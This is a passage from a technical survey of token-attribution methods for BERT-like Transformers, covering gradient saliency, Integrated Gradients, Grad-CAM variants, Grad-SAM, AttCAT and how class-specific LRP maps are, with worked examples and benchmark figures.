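CP-LRP avoids this error by not propagating relevance through the softmax, which is why You and colleagues use it as a comparison. On BERT, it agreed with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP did for short reviews and about equally well for long ones. This is surprising if a token's effect on attention matters, because leave-one-out scores include the effect of removing a token on other tokens' attention, while CP-LRP ignores it. Most likely, the effect is real, but AttnLRP often estimates it so poorly that leaving it out does less harm, at least on short texts.

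You and colleagues suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit when sending relevance back, so that neither the bracketing nor the slope of the softmax in isolation would matter. They compare this to merging a normalisation layer with the layer before it in image networks. They haven't built such a rule. It would have to replace the half-and-half split with a new way of dividing credit for the block's output between the token that supplied the content and the tokens that directed attention to it.

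## Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM on BERT

LRP changes how the backward pass treats attention, LayerNorm and activation functions. Gradient methods use the ordinary gradient, which any deep-learning library computes in one backward pass. They differ from one another in where in the network they take the gradient and what they multiply it by. The simplest take it at BERT's input, while Grad-CAM, originally a method for image networks, takes it near the output.

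### Gradients at the token vectors

Let $x_j$ be the vector of token $j$ at BERT's input. The gradient of the target logit with respect to it,

$$g_j = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_j},$$

is a list of 768 slopes, one for each entry of the vector. Plain gradient saliency scores the token by the length of this list:

$$r_j = \|g_j\|_2.$$

Gradient saliency measures how far a very small change to a token's vector could move the logit. The score is unsigned, and it doesn't measure what the token's current vector contributes to the logit.

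Suppose a classifier averages the vectors of $n$ tokens and multiplies the average by a weight vector $w$, so that the logit is $\frac1n\sum_j w\cdot x_j$. The gradient with respect to each token's vector is then $w/n$, so gradient saliency gives "superb", "dull" and the comma the same score, even if "superb" raises the logit, "dull" lowers it and the comma has no effect.

Gradient×Input, summed over a token's entries, gives the score $r_j = x_j\cdot g_j$. For the averaging classifier, this equals $w\cdot x_j/n$, the token's actual contribution. The score is signed and, like LRP's, estimates the token's share of the logit. Modarressi and colleagues instead took the length of the entry-by-entry product, which discards the sign.

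Gradient×Input assumes that the slope stays constant between the actual text and a zero vector, so its estimate fails when the logit has levelled off. For example, suppose the two adjectives in "superb, wonderful acting" each supply evidence of 1, and the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and both slopes are zero, so gradient saliency and Gradient×Input give both adjectives zero, as does leave-one-out.

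Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with such cases by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$r_j = (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_j}\Big|_{x' + \alpha(x - x')}\,d\alpha.$$

With (0, 0) as the baseline, each slope in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so each adjective gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1. In general, the scores add up to $z_t(x) - z_t(x')$. If the review has a positive logit of 1.2 and the baseline has 0.3, Integrated Gradients divides the difference of 0.9 among the tokens. Software replaces the integral with an average over, say, 50 points on the line, which takes 50 forward and backward passes.

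The scores depend on the baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. A demonstration page on Hugging Face uses two popular choices, the unknown-word token and the padding token.

An all-zero baseline can give every BERT token a score close to zero if the interpolation happens before the first LayerNorm. Every vector on the line is then a scaled-down copy of the real one, and LayerNorm cancels the scaling. The logit therefore stays constant along almost the whole line and changes only in a tiny stretch next to the baseline, where LayerNorm's constant $\epsilon$ matters. Averaging the gradient over 50 points would miss that stretch. Interpolating after the first LayerNorm avoids this problem, but with any baseline, the intermediate points don't represent real text. A vector halfway between padding and "superb", for example, doesn't correspond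 to any word.

*Explainable AI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients layer by layer to produce signed maps of supporting and opposing evidence. It reports that these attributions are more faithful than those of established methods on tasks including sentiment and long-document classification with BERT.

All these formulas can also start from a probability. With two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_j} = p_t(1-p_t)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial z_o}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

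where $z_o$ is the other class's logit. Apart from the factor in front, this is the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor is .21 for the review with a positive probability of 69%, and .001 for a text with 99.9%. Within one text it leaves the ranking of Gradient×Input scores unchanged, but it makes the scores of confident predictions tiny, so their sizes aren't comparable between texts.

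### Grad-CAM on image networks

A convolutional layer in an image network outputs one feature map $A^k$ per channel, with a value for each position in a coarse grid over the image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026) reviews 57 papers on methods that turn such maps into a heatmap for one class. Most of the methods take a weighted sum of the maps, with one weight per channel, and then usually remove negative values. They differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

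The original method, called CAM (class activation mapping), took them from the classifier. This works only if the network averages each feature map to a single number and passes these averages to a linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed that restriction with Grad-CAM in 2017. As Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) restate it in *AttCAT*, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the target logit at every position of a channel, averages it over the positions to get the channel's weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

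$$\alpha_k^t = \frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M^t_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^t A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ give the position in the grid and $Z$ is the number of positions. Grad-CAM discards negative values because the map is meant to show only what supports the target class. It then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image. The implementation in the deep-learning framework MindSpore uses bilinear interpolation for this step.

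In the networks that the original CAM was built for, averaging the slopes loses no information. Their logit is $\sum_k w_k \frac1Z\sum_{u,v}A^k_{uv}$ plus a bias, so the slope is $w_k/Z$ at every position, and Grad-CAM returns the CAM map divided by $Z$. In other networks the slope can vary between positions, and averaging discards that variation. Using one weight for all positions still makes some sense for a convolutional channel, because it applies the same filter everywhere. If the channel responds to striped fur, striped fur is probably evidence for "zebra" anywhere in the image.

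Eshghi and colleagues describe LayerCAM, a later variant that uses the positive gradient at each location instead of the average gradient. They also warn that gradients measure local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution, and can saturate, as they did for the two adjectives above.

### Finding a feature map in BERT

The obvious counterpart of the last convolutional layer is the output of BERT's layer 12, with tokens as positions and the 768 vector entries as channels. But the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector from that output, so the gradient is zero for every other token, as Chefer and colleagues point out. Changing the final vector of "dull", for example, has no effect on any logit.

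The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so a method that multiplies each final vector by its own gradient would give every word a score of zero. Grad-CAM hides this problem by averaging the gradients over all $n$ positions, which gives the [CLS] gradient divided by $n$, and applying that average to every token's final vector. The words then get nonzero scores, but these are computed from vectors that the classifier never uses. Fine-tuning also doesn't train these vectors to be informative. *GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding last-layer outputs as untrained in vision Transformers, which also classify from a class token.

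Chefer and colleagues get around this by moving one step back, to the attention matrices of the last layer, where the [CLS] position still takes in information from all the others. They take the [CLS] row of each head's matrix, drop the entry for [CLS] itself, and treat the heads as channels. For BERT-base this gives 12 channels with one attention weight per token. In the notation used so far, with $A^h$ for the matrix of head $h$ in layer 12,

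$$w_h = \frac1n\sum_j \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^h_{[\mathrm{CLS}],j}}, \qquad r_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_h w_h\,A^h_{[\mathrm{CLS}],j}\Big).$$

Implementations can differ in which gradients they average. Averaging over the whole $n \times n$ matrix instead of the [CLS] row makes little difference. The other rows affect only final vectors that the classifier does not use, so their gradients are zero and the larger average divides every head's weight by the same number. Including or excluding the entries for [CLS] and [SEP] matters more, because their gradients can be large in one head and small in another, which can change the heads' relative weights.

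Cheng and colleagues give the formula that shows what a head's weight measures. Let $u_h$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to the head's output at the [CLS] position, and $V^h_j$ the value vector of token $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^h_{[\mathrm{CLS}],j}} = u_h\cdot V^h_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_h = u_h\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_j V^h_j\Big).$$

Unlike rollout, the gradient depends on the value vectors. But the averaging reduces them to their mean, which weights every token equally, no matter how much the head attends to it.

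The vector $u_h$ also depends on the slope of the pooler's tanh, so the pooler neurons with the largest outputs may have almost no influence on the head weights.

### One weight for every token

Take the text "not good" and only two heads. The [CLS] row of head 1 gives "not" and "good" weights of .6 and .2, and that of head 2 gives them .1 and .7, with the rest going to the special tokens. Suppose the head weights for the positive class are −1 and 2. The weighted sums are

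$$\text{not: } -1\times.6 + 2\times.1 = -.4, \qquad \text{good: } -1\times.2 + 2\times.7 = 1.2,$$

and after removing the negative part, the map for "positive" is (0, 1.2). If the negative logit always moves by the opposite amount, its head weights are 1 and −2. The sums change sign, and the map for "negative" is (.4, 0). This looks like a good explanation, with "good" as evidence for positive and "not" as evidence for negative.

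Gradients that imply different token scores can produce the same head weights. Suppose the gradient of the positive logit is −1 at both words in head 1, while in head 2 it is 5 at "not" and −1 at "good". The averages are −1 and 2, as before. But multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient and summing over the heads gives −.6 + .5 = −.1 for "not" and −.2 − .7 = −.9 for "good".

| Scores for ("not", "good") | Target "positive" | Target "negative" |
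|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, one weight per head | (0, 1.2) | (.4, 0) |
| Each attention weight times its own gradient | (−.1, −.9) | (.1, .9) |

In the second row, both words count against the positive class, and "good" counts against it more. BERT could plausibly behave this way, since by the last layer the vector at "good" may represent "not good". Grad-CAM puts "good" under the wrong class because of the gradient of 5 at "not", a word that gets only .1 of head 2's attention. Averaging turns this gradient into a weight of 2 for the whole head, which then multiplies the .7 that the head gives to "good".

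An attention head has little in common with a convolutional filter here, because the same head can collect vectors that push the logit in opposite directions, depending on the token at each position. There is therefore less reason to expect one weight to suit all of those vectors.

Attention weights are never negative, so the map is blank if all 12 head weights are negative for the target class. If all 12 are equal and positive, the map is the last layer's raw attention averaged over the heads, up to a constant factor.

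The bias in the value vectors is also a problem. BERT adds the same learned vector $b_V$ to every token's value in a head. Since attention weights sum to one, this adds the same amount to the head's output wherever the head attends. A programmer could therefore move that amount into the bias of the output projection without changing any prediction. But the move changes every attention gradient in the head by the same amount, $u_h\cdot b_V$, and so changes the head's weight. If it changed the weight of head 1 from −1 to 1, the positive map would go from (0, 1.2) to (.8, 1.6). You et al. objected that AttnLRP depends on how a programmer writes out a product, and Grad-CAM on attention is open to a similar objection. The practical effect depends on the size of the biases.

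### Keeping a gradient for each attention weight

The remedy for averaging is to leave it out. Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, multiply every attention weight by the positive part of its own gradient, and average the products over all layers, heads and attending tokens:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(l,h)}_{ij}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\right).$$

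$H$ is the number of heads in a layer. A token scores high if other tokens attend to it and more attention to it would raise the target logit. The special tokens get a score of minus infinity, which puts them last in the ranking.

Applied to the example, without the constant in front, this gives (.5, 0) for "positive" and (.6, .9) for "negative". "Good" is now under the class it supports. But "not" has a high score for both classes, because Grad-SAM removes negative gradients *before* it adds up the heads, so the −.6 from head 1 does not cancel the .5 from head 2. Grad-CAM removes negative values after adding up the heads, so no token can appear in both of its maps when the two logits move in opposite directions.

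Barkan and colleagues remove the negative gradients early because they found that many attention weights in BERT-base are close to zero and have negative gradients. Together, these can drown out the few weights with positive gradients.

Their ablation supports clipping the gradient. They kept only the top-ranked 30% of tokens in each IMDB review, masked the rest, and measured BERT's macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The score was .957 on full reviews. It fell to .743 when they ranked tokens by attention times the unclipped gradient, but only to .949 with Grad-SAM. Clipped gradients alone reached .946, so nearly all the benefit comes from the clipping. Attention weights alone reached .837.

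On AG News, where BERT sorts news articles into four topics, Grad-SAM reached .921 and attention alone .855. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Grad-SAM because it explains the *correct* class. When BERT would have chosen another topic, Grad-SAM can select words that point to the right one, while attention weights do not depend on the label.

Grad-SAM doesn't trace attention back through the layers, so it gives the position of "dull" equal credit for attention in layer 1, where the vector at that position still mostly represents "dull", and in layer 12, where it may represent the whole review.

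### Hidden vectors instead of attention weights

Another group of adaptations goes back to vectors as the feature map, but takes them from layers below the last, where gradients reach every position. In AttCAT, Qiang and colleagues multiply each token's vector after layer $l$ by its gradient, entry by entry:

$$\mathrm{CAT}^{(l)}_j = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial X^{(l)}_j}\odot X^{(l)}_j.$$

This method computes Gradient×Input at a hidden layer, multiplies the result by the token's attention weights, averages over the heads, and sums over all the layers. It leaves out Grad-CAM's last step of removing negative values, so the scores can be positive or negative.

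Using the vectors accounts for the residual connection, which a map of attention weights omits. Qiang and colleagues cite a measurement in which three times as much information flowed through BERT's residual connections as through its attention heads. This fits the earlier finding by Kobayashi's group that BERT mostly preserves each token's vector.

The AttCAT paper introduces the method by writing the logit as a weighted sum of the final token vectors, with gradients as the weights. For a classifier that reads only [CLS], the weights for all other tokens are zero, so layer 12 adds nothing to any word's score, which comes entirely from the lower layers. Because AttCAT sums scores across layers, it can also count the same evidence about "superb" three times if the residual connections carry it through layers 3, 4 and 5. The scores are useful for ranking tokens, but they are not shares of the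 logit.

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, use a single layer, and try to work out which input words its vectors represent. They begin with the same product as AttCAT and add up its entries to get one score per position:

$$s_i^{(l)} = X_i^{(l)}\cdot\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial X_i^{(l)}}.$$

Some papers use the name "Grad-CAM" for a method that keeps a separate gradient for each position instead of averaging the gradients across positions. At layer 0, the embeddings, this method is Gradient×Input with the negative scores removed. The name therefore covers quite different calculations on BERT-like models, and results for one are weak evidence about another.

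At a later layer, position 5 no longer stands only for token 5. To translate positions back into words, Hou and Castanon reuse the part of the pretrained model that guesses masked words. Given a vector, it returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. They keep the probabilities of words that occur in the input and use them to pass on each position's score:

$$r_w = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i P^{(l)}_{iw}\,s^{(l)}_i\Big),$$

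where $P^{(l)}_{iw}$ is the probability of word $w$ given the vector at position $i$. Suppose the position of "dull" has a score of 2 at layer 7, and the probabilities are .6 for "dull", .1 for "plot" and .3 for words that aren't in the review. Then "dull" gets 1.2, "plot" gets .2, and the remaining .6 is lost. A word that occurs twice gets a single score. An optional threshold restricts each position to its most probable words.

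The masked-word head was trained only on the output of the last layer, before fine-tuning. Hou and Castanon argue that it still works on other layers and after fine-tuning because the vectors in all layers lie in the same space and fine-tuning changes the network little. Even if that is right, the head estimates which words fit at a position, and these may not be the words that the information there came from. For example, information from "acting" could change the vector at "superb" a great deal without making "acting" a likely word there.

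The method was tested on RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers like BERT-base. One test reveals tokens in order of importance, the other hides them in order of importance, and both track the model's accuracy. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for each test, where higher is better for revealing tokens and lower is better for hiding them.

| Method | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
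|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .748 | .770 | .829 | .841 |
| Layer 0, no decoding | .797 | .713 | .853 | .804 |
| Best decoded layer | .867 | .609 | .895 | .739 |
| Integrated Gradients | .804 | .756 | .897 | .661 |

The best decoded layer was layer 7 on SST-2 and layer 6 on AG News. Both clearly beat layer 0, but layer 0 was tested without decoding, so the improvement could come from the change of layer, the decoding, or both. Hou and Castanon also chose the best layers using results from these same tests, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

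Integrated Gradients is harder to compare on SST-2 because its results there are for RoBERTa-large, a larger model. On AG News, it did about as well as the decoded method on the revealing test and better on the hiding test, but it needed many passes instead of the decoded method's single backward pass.

Hou and Castanon explain the success of the middle layers by what each part of BERT encodes. Researchers associate the lower layers with word order, the middle layers with syntax and the final layers with the task. A gradient that stops at layer 7 depends only on the network above it, so it leaves out earlier processing that may be irrelevant to the task. This supports Grad-CAM's practice of stopping early, but around the middle of the network rather than at the last layer, where Chefer and colleagues stop.

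In GradToken, Cheng and colleagues compute the gradient of the target score with respect to the class token's query in the last layer, compare it with the keys of the other tokens to get a relevance map, and refine the map with attention matrices from lower layers. They tested the method on images, and it is not yet clear how well it works on text.

### How much of the network each method covers

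| Method | What it reads | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, Gradient×Input | Gradients at the input, after they pass through every layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | The same, averaged between baseline and input | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| Grad-CAM on BERT | [CLS] attention in the last layer, and its gradients | One forward pass, and a backward pass as far as the last layer |
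| Rollout | Attention matrices of all layers, without gradients | One forward pass |
| LRP | Relevance at the input, after it passes through every layer | One forward pass and one modified backward pass |

Suppose the [CLS] position attends to "dull" in layer 5, and the residual connections carry that information up to the classifier. If the heads in layer 12 don't attend to "dull" again, Grad-CAM gives the word little or no attribution, however much it lowered the positive logit, because the evidence reaches layer 12 inside the [CLS] vector and bypasses the attention heads. Rollout includes the attention from layer 5, but its score doesn't show whether "dull" raised or lowered the positive logit. LRP starts from the chosen logit and follows the residual connections down to layer 5, where its attention rule can assign negative relevance to "dull".

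## Which methods respond to the class being explained

LRP, the gradient methods and Grad-CAM all start from the logit of a chosen class, which makes a class-specific map possible but doesn't guarantee one. Some LRP rules return almost the same map whichever class they start from, and Grad-CAM's map for one class sometimes shows evidence for the other.

### Methods with no class to change

Rollout and raw attention are class-agnostic by construction, but software can obscure this. PyHealth, a Python library for models of patient records, has a rollout function that accepts a target class but ignores it. The argument is there so that users can call the function like the library's class-specific methods. The developers document this, and their example stores the result for class 1 in a variable named `same`. But a user who misses the note and loops over the classes gets identical maps that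 look like separate explanations.

A class-agnostic map can still depend on the task, since fine-tuning changes the attention weights. Cheng and colleagues found that attention in vision Transformers separates objects from the background but not one object from another. They suggest this happens because no label directly supervises the class token's query, so the query mixes the features of all classes. For a review, the equivalent map would highlight "superb" and "dull" without showing which class each word supports.

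In most of the film reviews for which Chefer and colleagues explained BERT's predictions, rollout concentrated on [SEP], as the rough estimate from BERT's average attention suggested it would. Deiseroth and colleagues attribute rollout's emphasis on irrelevant tokens partly to its being class-agnostic. This explains why "dull" can score high when the class being explained is "positive", but not why [SEP] does. A better explanation for [SEP] is that rollout ignores the value vectors.

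### Explaining the predicted class, then the true one

Chefer and colleagues tested how methods respond to a change of class on ViT-base, an image Transformer built much like BERT. They used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 classes. For each image, they explained the predicted class and then the true class. In both cases, they removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They expected class-specific methods to do better when explaining the true class.

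A higher score is better when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and a lower score is better when the most relevant are removed first. Rollout and raw attention have only one score per test because their maps are the same whichever class is being explained.

| Method | Least relevant first: predicted class | True class | Most relevant first: predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
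| Rollout | 53.10 | – | 20.05 | – |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | – | 23.99 | – |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |

Both versions of LRP were class-agnostic in practice. Grad-CAM's improvement of 0.5 points in each test came entirely from images that the model gets wrong, since the predicted and true classes are the same for all the others. If the model were wrong on one image in five, for example, Grad-CAM's gain on those images would be 2.5 points, while LRP's would be at most about 0.1.

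Pictures with two animals suggest that the scores matched because the maps were nearly the same, not by chance. When Chefer and colleagues switched the target from dog to cat, or from elephant to zebra, the LRP maps barely changed. Of the existing methods, only Grad-CAM produced a different map.

Rollout and partial LRP still beat Grad-CAM in both faithfulness tests, even though, unlike Grad-CAM, neither distinguishes between classes. A map can often do well on these tests by finding the main object, particularly when the image contains only one object.

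Grad-CAM doesn't always respond to the class, even on the convolutional networks it was designed for. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's two most probable classes, and tested whether the median overlap was below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed this test with DenseNet but not with ResNet, VGG or ConvNeXt. With DenseNet, it passed at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for the average class, but failed at a later normalisation layer, where nearly all channels are active.

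Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps for every class and changes only the channel weights. If the strongest channels have similar weights for two classes, the two attribution maps will look alike. Grad-CAM is therefore class-specific only for some combinations of model and layer.

### Two classes: copies and mirror images

Many BERT classifiers have only two classes, which makes their maps easier to predict. The two probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients are exact negatives:

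$$p_{+} + p_{-} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial p_{-}}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial p_{+}}{\partial x_j}.$$

Gradient saliency takes the length of this gradient, and a vector has the same length as its negative. The saliency maps for "positive" and "negative" are therefore identical for every text and every set of weights. Gradient×Input keeps the sign, so a score of 0.2 for "superb" under one class becomes −0.2 under the other. Scores also change sign between classes for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and for leave-one-out computed from probabilities.

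Neither result shows whether a method is faithful. The unsigned maps are identical because of the algebra, not because the method failed to find the evidence for each class. Two mirror-image maps contain no more information than one signed map.

Logits have no such constraint, because a word can raise or lower both. Suppose Gradient×Input gives these scores:

| Quantity explained | superb | dull |
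|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Negative logit | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Average of the two | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Positive logit minus negative logit | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Both logit maps rank "superb" first, so they look nearly class-agnostic. Their average, which is the part they share, is so much larger than their difference that the difference is hard to see, even though only the difference affects the prediction.

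The shared part should usually be small in a two-class BERT because of how fine-tuning works. With the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal L$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If a positive review gets probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, the two gradients are −0.31 and 0.31. Each training step therefore changes the two rows of the final weight matrix by equal and opposite amounts. The sum of the rows keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay, while their difference learns the task. The two logit maps should then be close to mirror images as well.

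With more than two classes, two of them can share a lot of evidence. In a news classifier, a word like "software" might raise the logits for both business and technology. The gradients have to sum to zero only across all the logits, so two related classes can have similar maps even when the method is working correctly.

### The evidence on BERT

The most direct evidence on BERT comes from Chefer and colleagues, who explained both the correct class and the opposite one for a set of film reviews. Partial LRP gave almost the same explanation for both classes. It highlighted positive and negative words from the same sentences. The researchers think this helps it in plausibility tests, because the annotators marked whole sentences.

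Grad-CAM's maps did change with the class, but they often highlighted evidence for the opposite class. In a negative review of the monster film *Deep Rising*, which BERT classified correctly, Grad-CAM's map for "positive" highlighted evidence for "negative". Chefer and colleagues call this sign reversal. They don't identify its cause, but averaging the gradients within each head can produce it, as in the "not good" example.

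A few reviews can't show how often any of this happens, and there still seems to be no quantitative test that swaps the class on BERT. The closest study is *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), which used LRP, Gradient×Input and gradient norms to explain classifiers based on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 on four datasets. Explanations of a class on its own agreed closely with explanations of that class in contrast to an alternative.

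This is indirect evidence that the shared part is small. If it had dominated the single-class maps, as in the table above, contrasting the classes would have changed the ranking of many words. The evidence is weakest for gradient norms, which are unsigned and can pick out the same words in both settings. Eberle and colleagues also kept the main class fixed, so they didn't measure the effect of swapping it.

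Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, computed a map for every class on BERT and tried to predict BERT's confidence from the distance between the predicted class's map and the others. They reasoned that when BERT is confident, the key words should score high for one class and low for the rest. Three methods that perturb the input predicted confidence better than the gradient methods did. This may show that the gradient maps differ less between classes, but the perturbation methods had an advantage because they compute their scores from changes in the model's output.

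Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, replaced the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier with random ones, starting with the final layer. Randomising only that layer is close to swapping the class, because the encoder stays intact but the logit now depends on a random direction in the pooled vector. After this first step, the median cosine similarity between the new Integrated Gradients maps and the originals was close to zero.

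A median near zero doesn't prove that the maps were unrelated, because it could also occur if random weights only flipped the sign of the same map in half of the trials, splitting the similarities between 1 and −1. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that BERT behaves like an image network. On the image network Inception, the maps kept much of their structure after the weights were randomised, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, which preserves the outline of the picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that, on BERT, summing over a token's vector entries largely cancels this effect.

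### How positive-only LRP loses the class

The logits of a two-class BERT contain clear class information, so the backward pass must remove it from partial LRP's maps. The positive-only rule is the likely cause.

Each step of this rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix $M$ of non-negative shares. For $K$ steps,

$$R(t) = M^{(1)}M^{(2)}\cdots M^{(K)}\,e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. The forward pass fixes all the matrices, so changing the class changes only $e_t$.

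Take two classes and let every matrix be

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} .7 & .3\\ .3 & .7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of a rollout matrix converge in much the same way as two vectors that are repeatedly averaged with each other. If each step replaces each vector with 0.7 of itself plus 0.3 of the other, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) after one step, (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58) after two, and about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53) after three. Nothing cancels, because none of the weights are negative.

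*When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Every class then gets the same map, apart from its scale. The paper also tests a wide range of methods that modify the backward pass, and nearly all of them return maps that don't depend on the later layers' weights. For an image of a cat and a dog, for example, the maps for the two animals look alike.

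Partial LRP stops at the last attention layer, but BERT's layers are wide enough that they can mix the relevance quickly even over this short distance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the two classes have exactly opposite weights in the final layer. Each of the pooler's 768 output neurons then supports only one class, so LRP assigns the two classes' relevance to entirely different neurons, about 384 each. In the next step, each of the pooler's 768 inputs receives small shares from hundreds of neurons, whichever class is being explained. If the pooler's weights were random, these sums would be so similar that the cosine similarity between the two classes' relevance would rise from 0 to about .99 in one step.

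The calculation makes it less surprising that even partial LRP barely responds to the class. However, BERT's weights aren't random, and its residual connections slow the mixing by passing some relevance directly to the layer below.

For text, CP-LRP and AttnLRP normally use the basic or epsilon rule in linear layers, so their matrices contain negative entries and the proof doesn't apply. But negative entries alone don't always prevent convergence. *When Explanations Lie* finds that most versions of the alpha-beta rule converge even though they pass on negative relevance, while the basic rule, which equals Gradient×Input in a ReLU network, doesn't converge.

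The two-class case gives a more direct reason for optimism. CP-LRP and AttnLRP can both run as a modified Gradient×Input, so a token's score has the form

$$r_j(t) = w_t\cdot v_j,$$

where $w_t$ is the target class's row in the final layer and $v_j$ is a vector that doesn't depend on the class. If the two rows are opposites, every score changes sign when the class changes, however many layers the relevance passes through. On a two-class BERT, both methods should therefore give maps that are close to mirror images.

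This doesn't settle what happens with many classes, where the rows can be similar. It also doesn't fully cover the AttnLRP version that Achtibat and colleagues used for images. That version has a linear rule closer to the positive-only rule and would be worth testing directly.

### Contrasting classes within LRP

The usual remedy is to subtract the relevance of other classes, which removes the shared part. Contrastive LRP, which Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed in 2018, runs LRP once from the target class and once from the other classes with the same total relevance. It subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive part. Softmax-gradient LRP instead starts from the gradient of the target's probability with respect to each logit:

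$$R_t = p_t(1-p_t), \qquad R_k = -p_t\,p_k \quad (k \ne t).$$

These values sum to zero, and the most probable rival class has the most negative value. The simplest option is to explain the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did for verb forms and Ali and colleagues for names.

LRP's rules are linear in the starting relevance, so subtracting two maps is the same as starting with relevance of opposite signs at two outputs. For "superb acting, dull plot", with logits of 1.2 and 0.4, the starting values for explaining "positive" are:

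| Version | Positive output | Negative output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 1.2 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Difference of logits | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The choice of starting relevance matters under the basic rule because the rule divides that relevance by the logit. Starting from 1.2 and −1.2 multiplies the contributions to the positive logit by 1 and those to the negative logit by −3. Starting from the softmax-gradient values produces the same three-to-one imbalance. Only starting from the difference of logits gives the contributions to both logits equal weight.

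Negative logits make this worse. Suppose the logits are 1 and −1, and their starting relevances are also 1 and −1. Dividing −1 by −1 gives +1, so the basic rule adds the contributions to the two logits instead of subtracting them. If the logits depend on the words in exactly opposite ways, the contributions cancel and the map is blank. Explaining the difference of the logits avoids the problem because the relevances then start at 1 and +1. In code based on modified gradients, calling `backward()` on the difference is enough.

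Under the positive-only rule, equal and opposite starting values make more sense, because the rule only divides relevance into shares. But the maps for the two classes may be nearly identical, so subtracting one from the other may leave little. If the two maps give "superb" .41 and .40, and "dull" .40 and .41, the differences are .01 and −.01. A heatmap scaled to its largest value would still show "superb" in full colour for the positive class and "dull" in full colour for the negative one. The differences might be real evidence or might come from details of the rule, and the heatmap wouldn't show which.

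Contrastive maps for two classes also have to change when the classes are swapped, because reversing the order of subtraction flips the sign of every score. Passing a class-swap test is therefore no evidence that the maps are faithful. They still need a perturbation test to check whether removing a token moves the two logits apart or together in the direction its sign indicates.

Williamson and colleagues propose CASE, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient of the target class and removes the part that points along the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. This reduced the overlap between classes enough to pass their test on all four image networks. On VGG, however, removing the top 5% of pixels ranked by each of three older methods lowered the predicted class's probability more than removing the top 5% ranked by CASE. This makes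 sense because features shared by several classes can support the prediction without helping to separate it from competing classes.

CASE would be a poor choice for a two-class BERT because the only other class has a gradient that points almost exactly the opposite way. Removing the part of the gradient along that direction removes nearly everything, including the evidence that separates the classes. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none with a gradient close to zero, but their networks had at least 100 classes.

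With more than two classes, a contrast also requires choosing an alternative class. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a biography that a classifier labels "dentist". The evidence for dentist over accountant can differ from the evidence for dentist over surgeon, since medical vocabulary might explain only the first contrast. A single contrast with the average of all classes would not separate the two.

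### When one map for every class is enough

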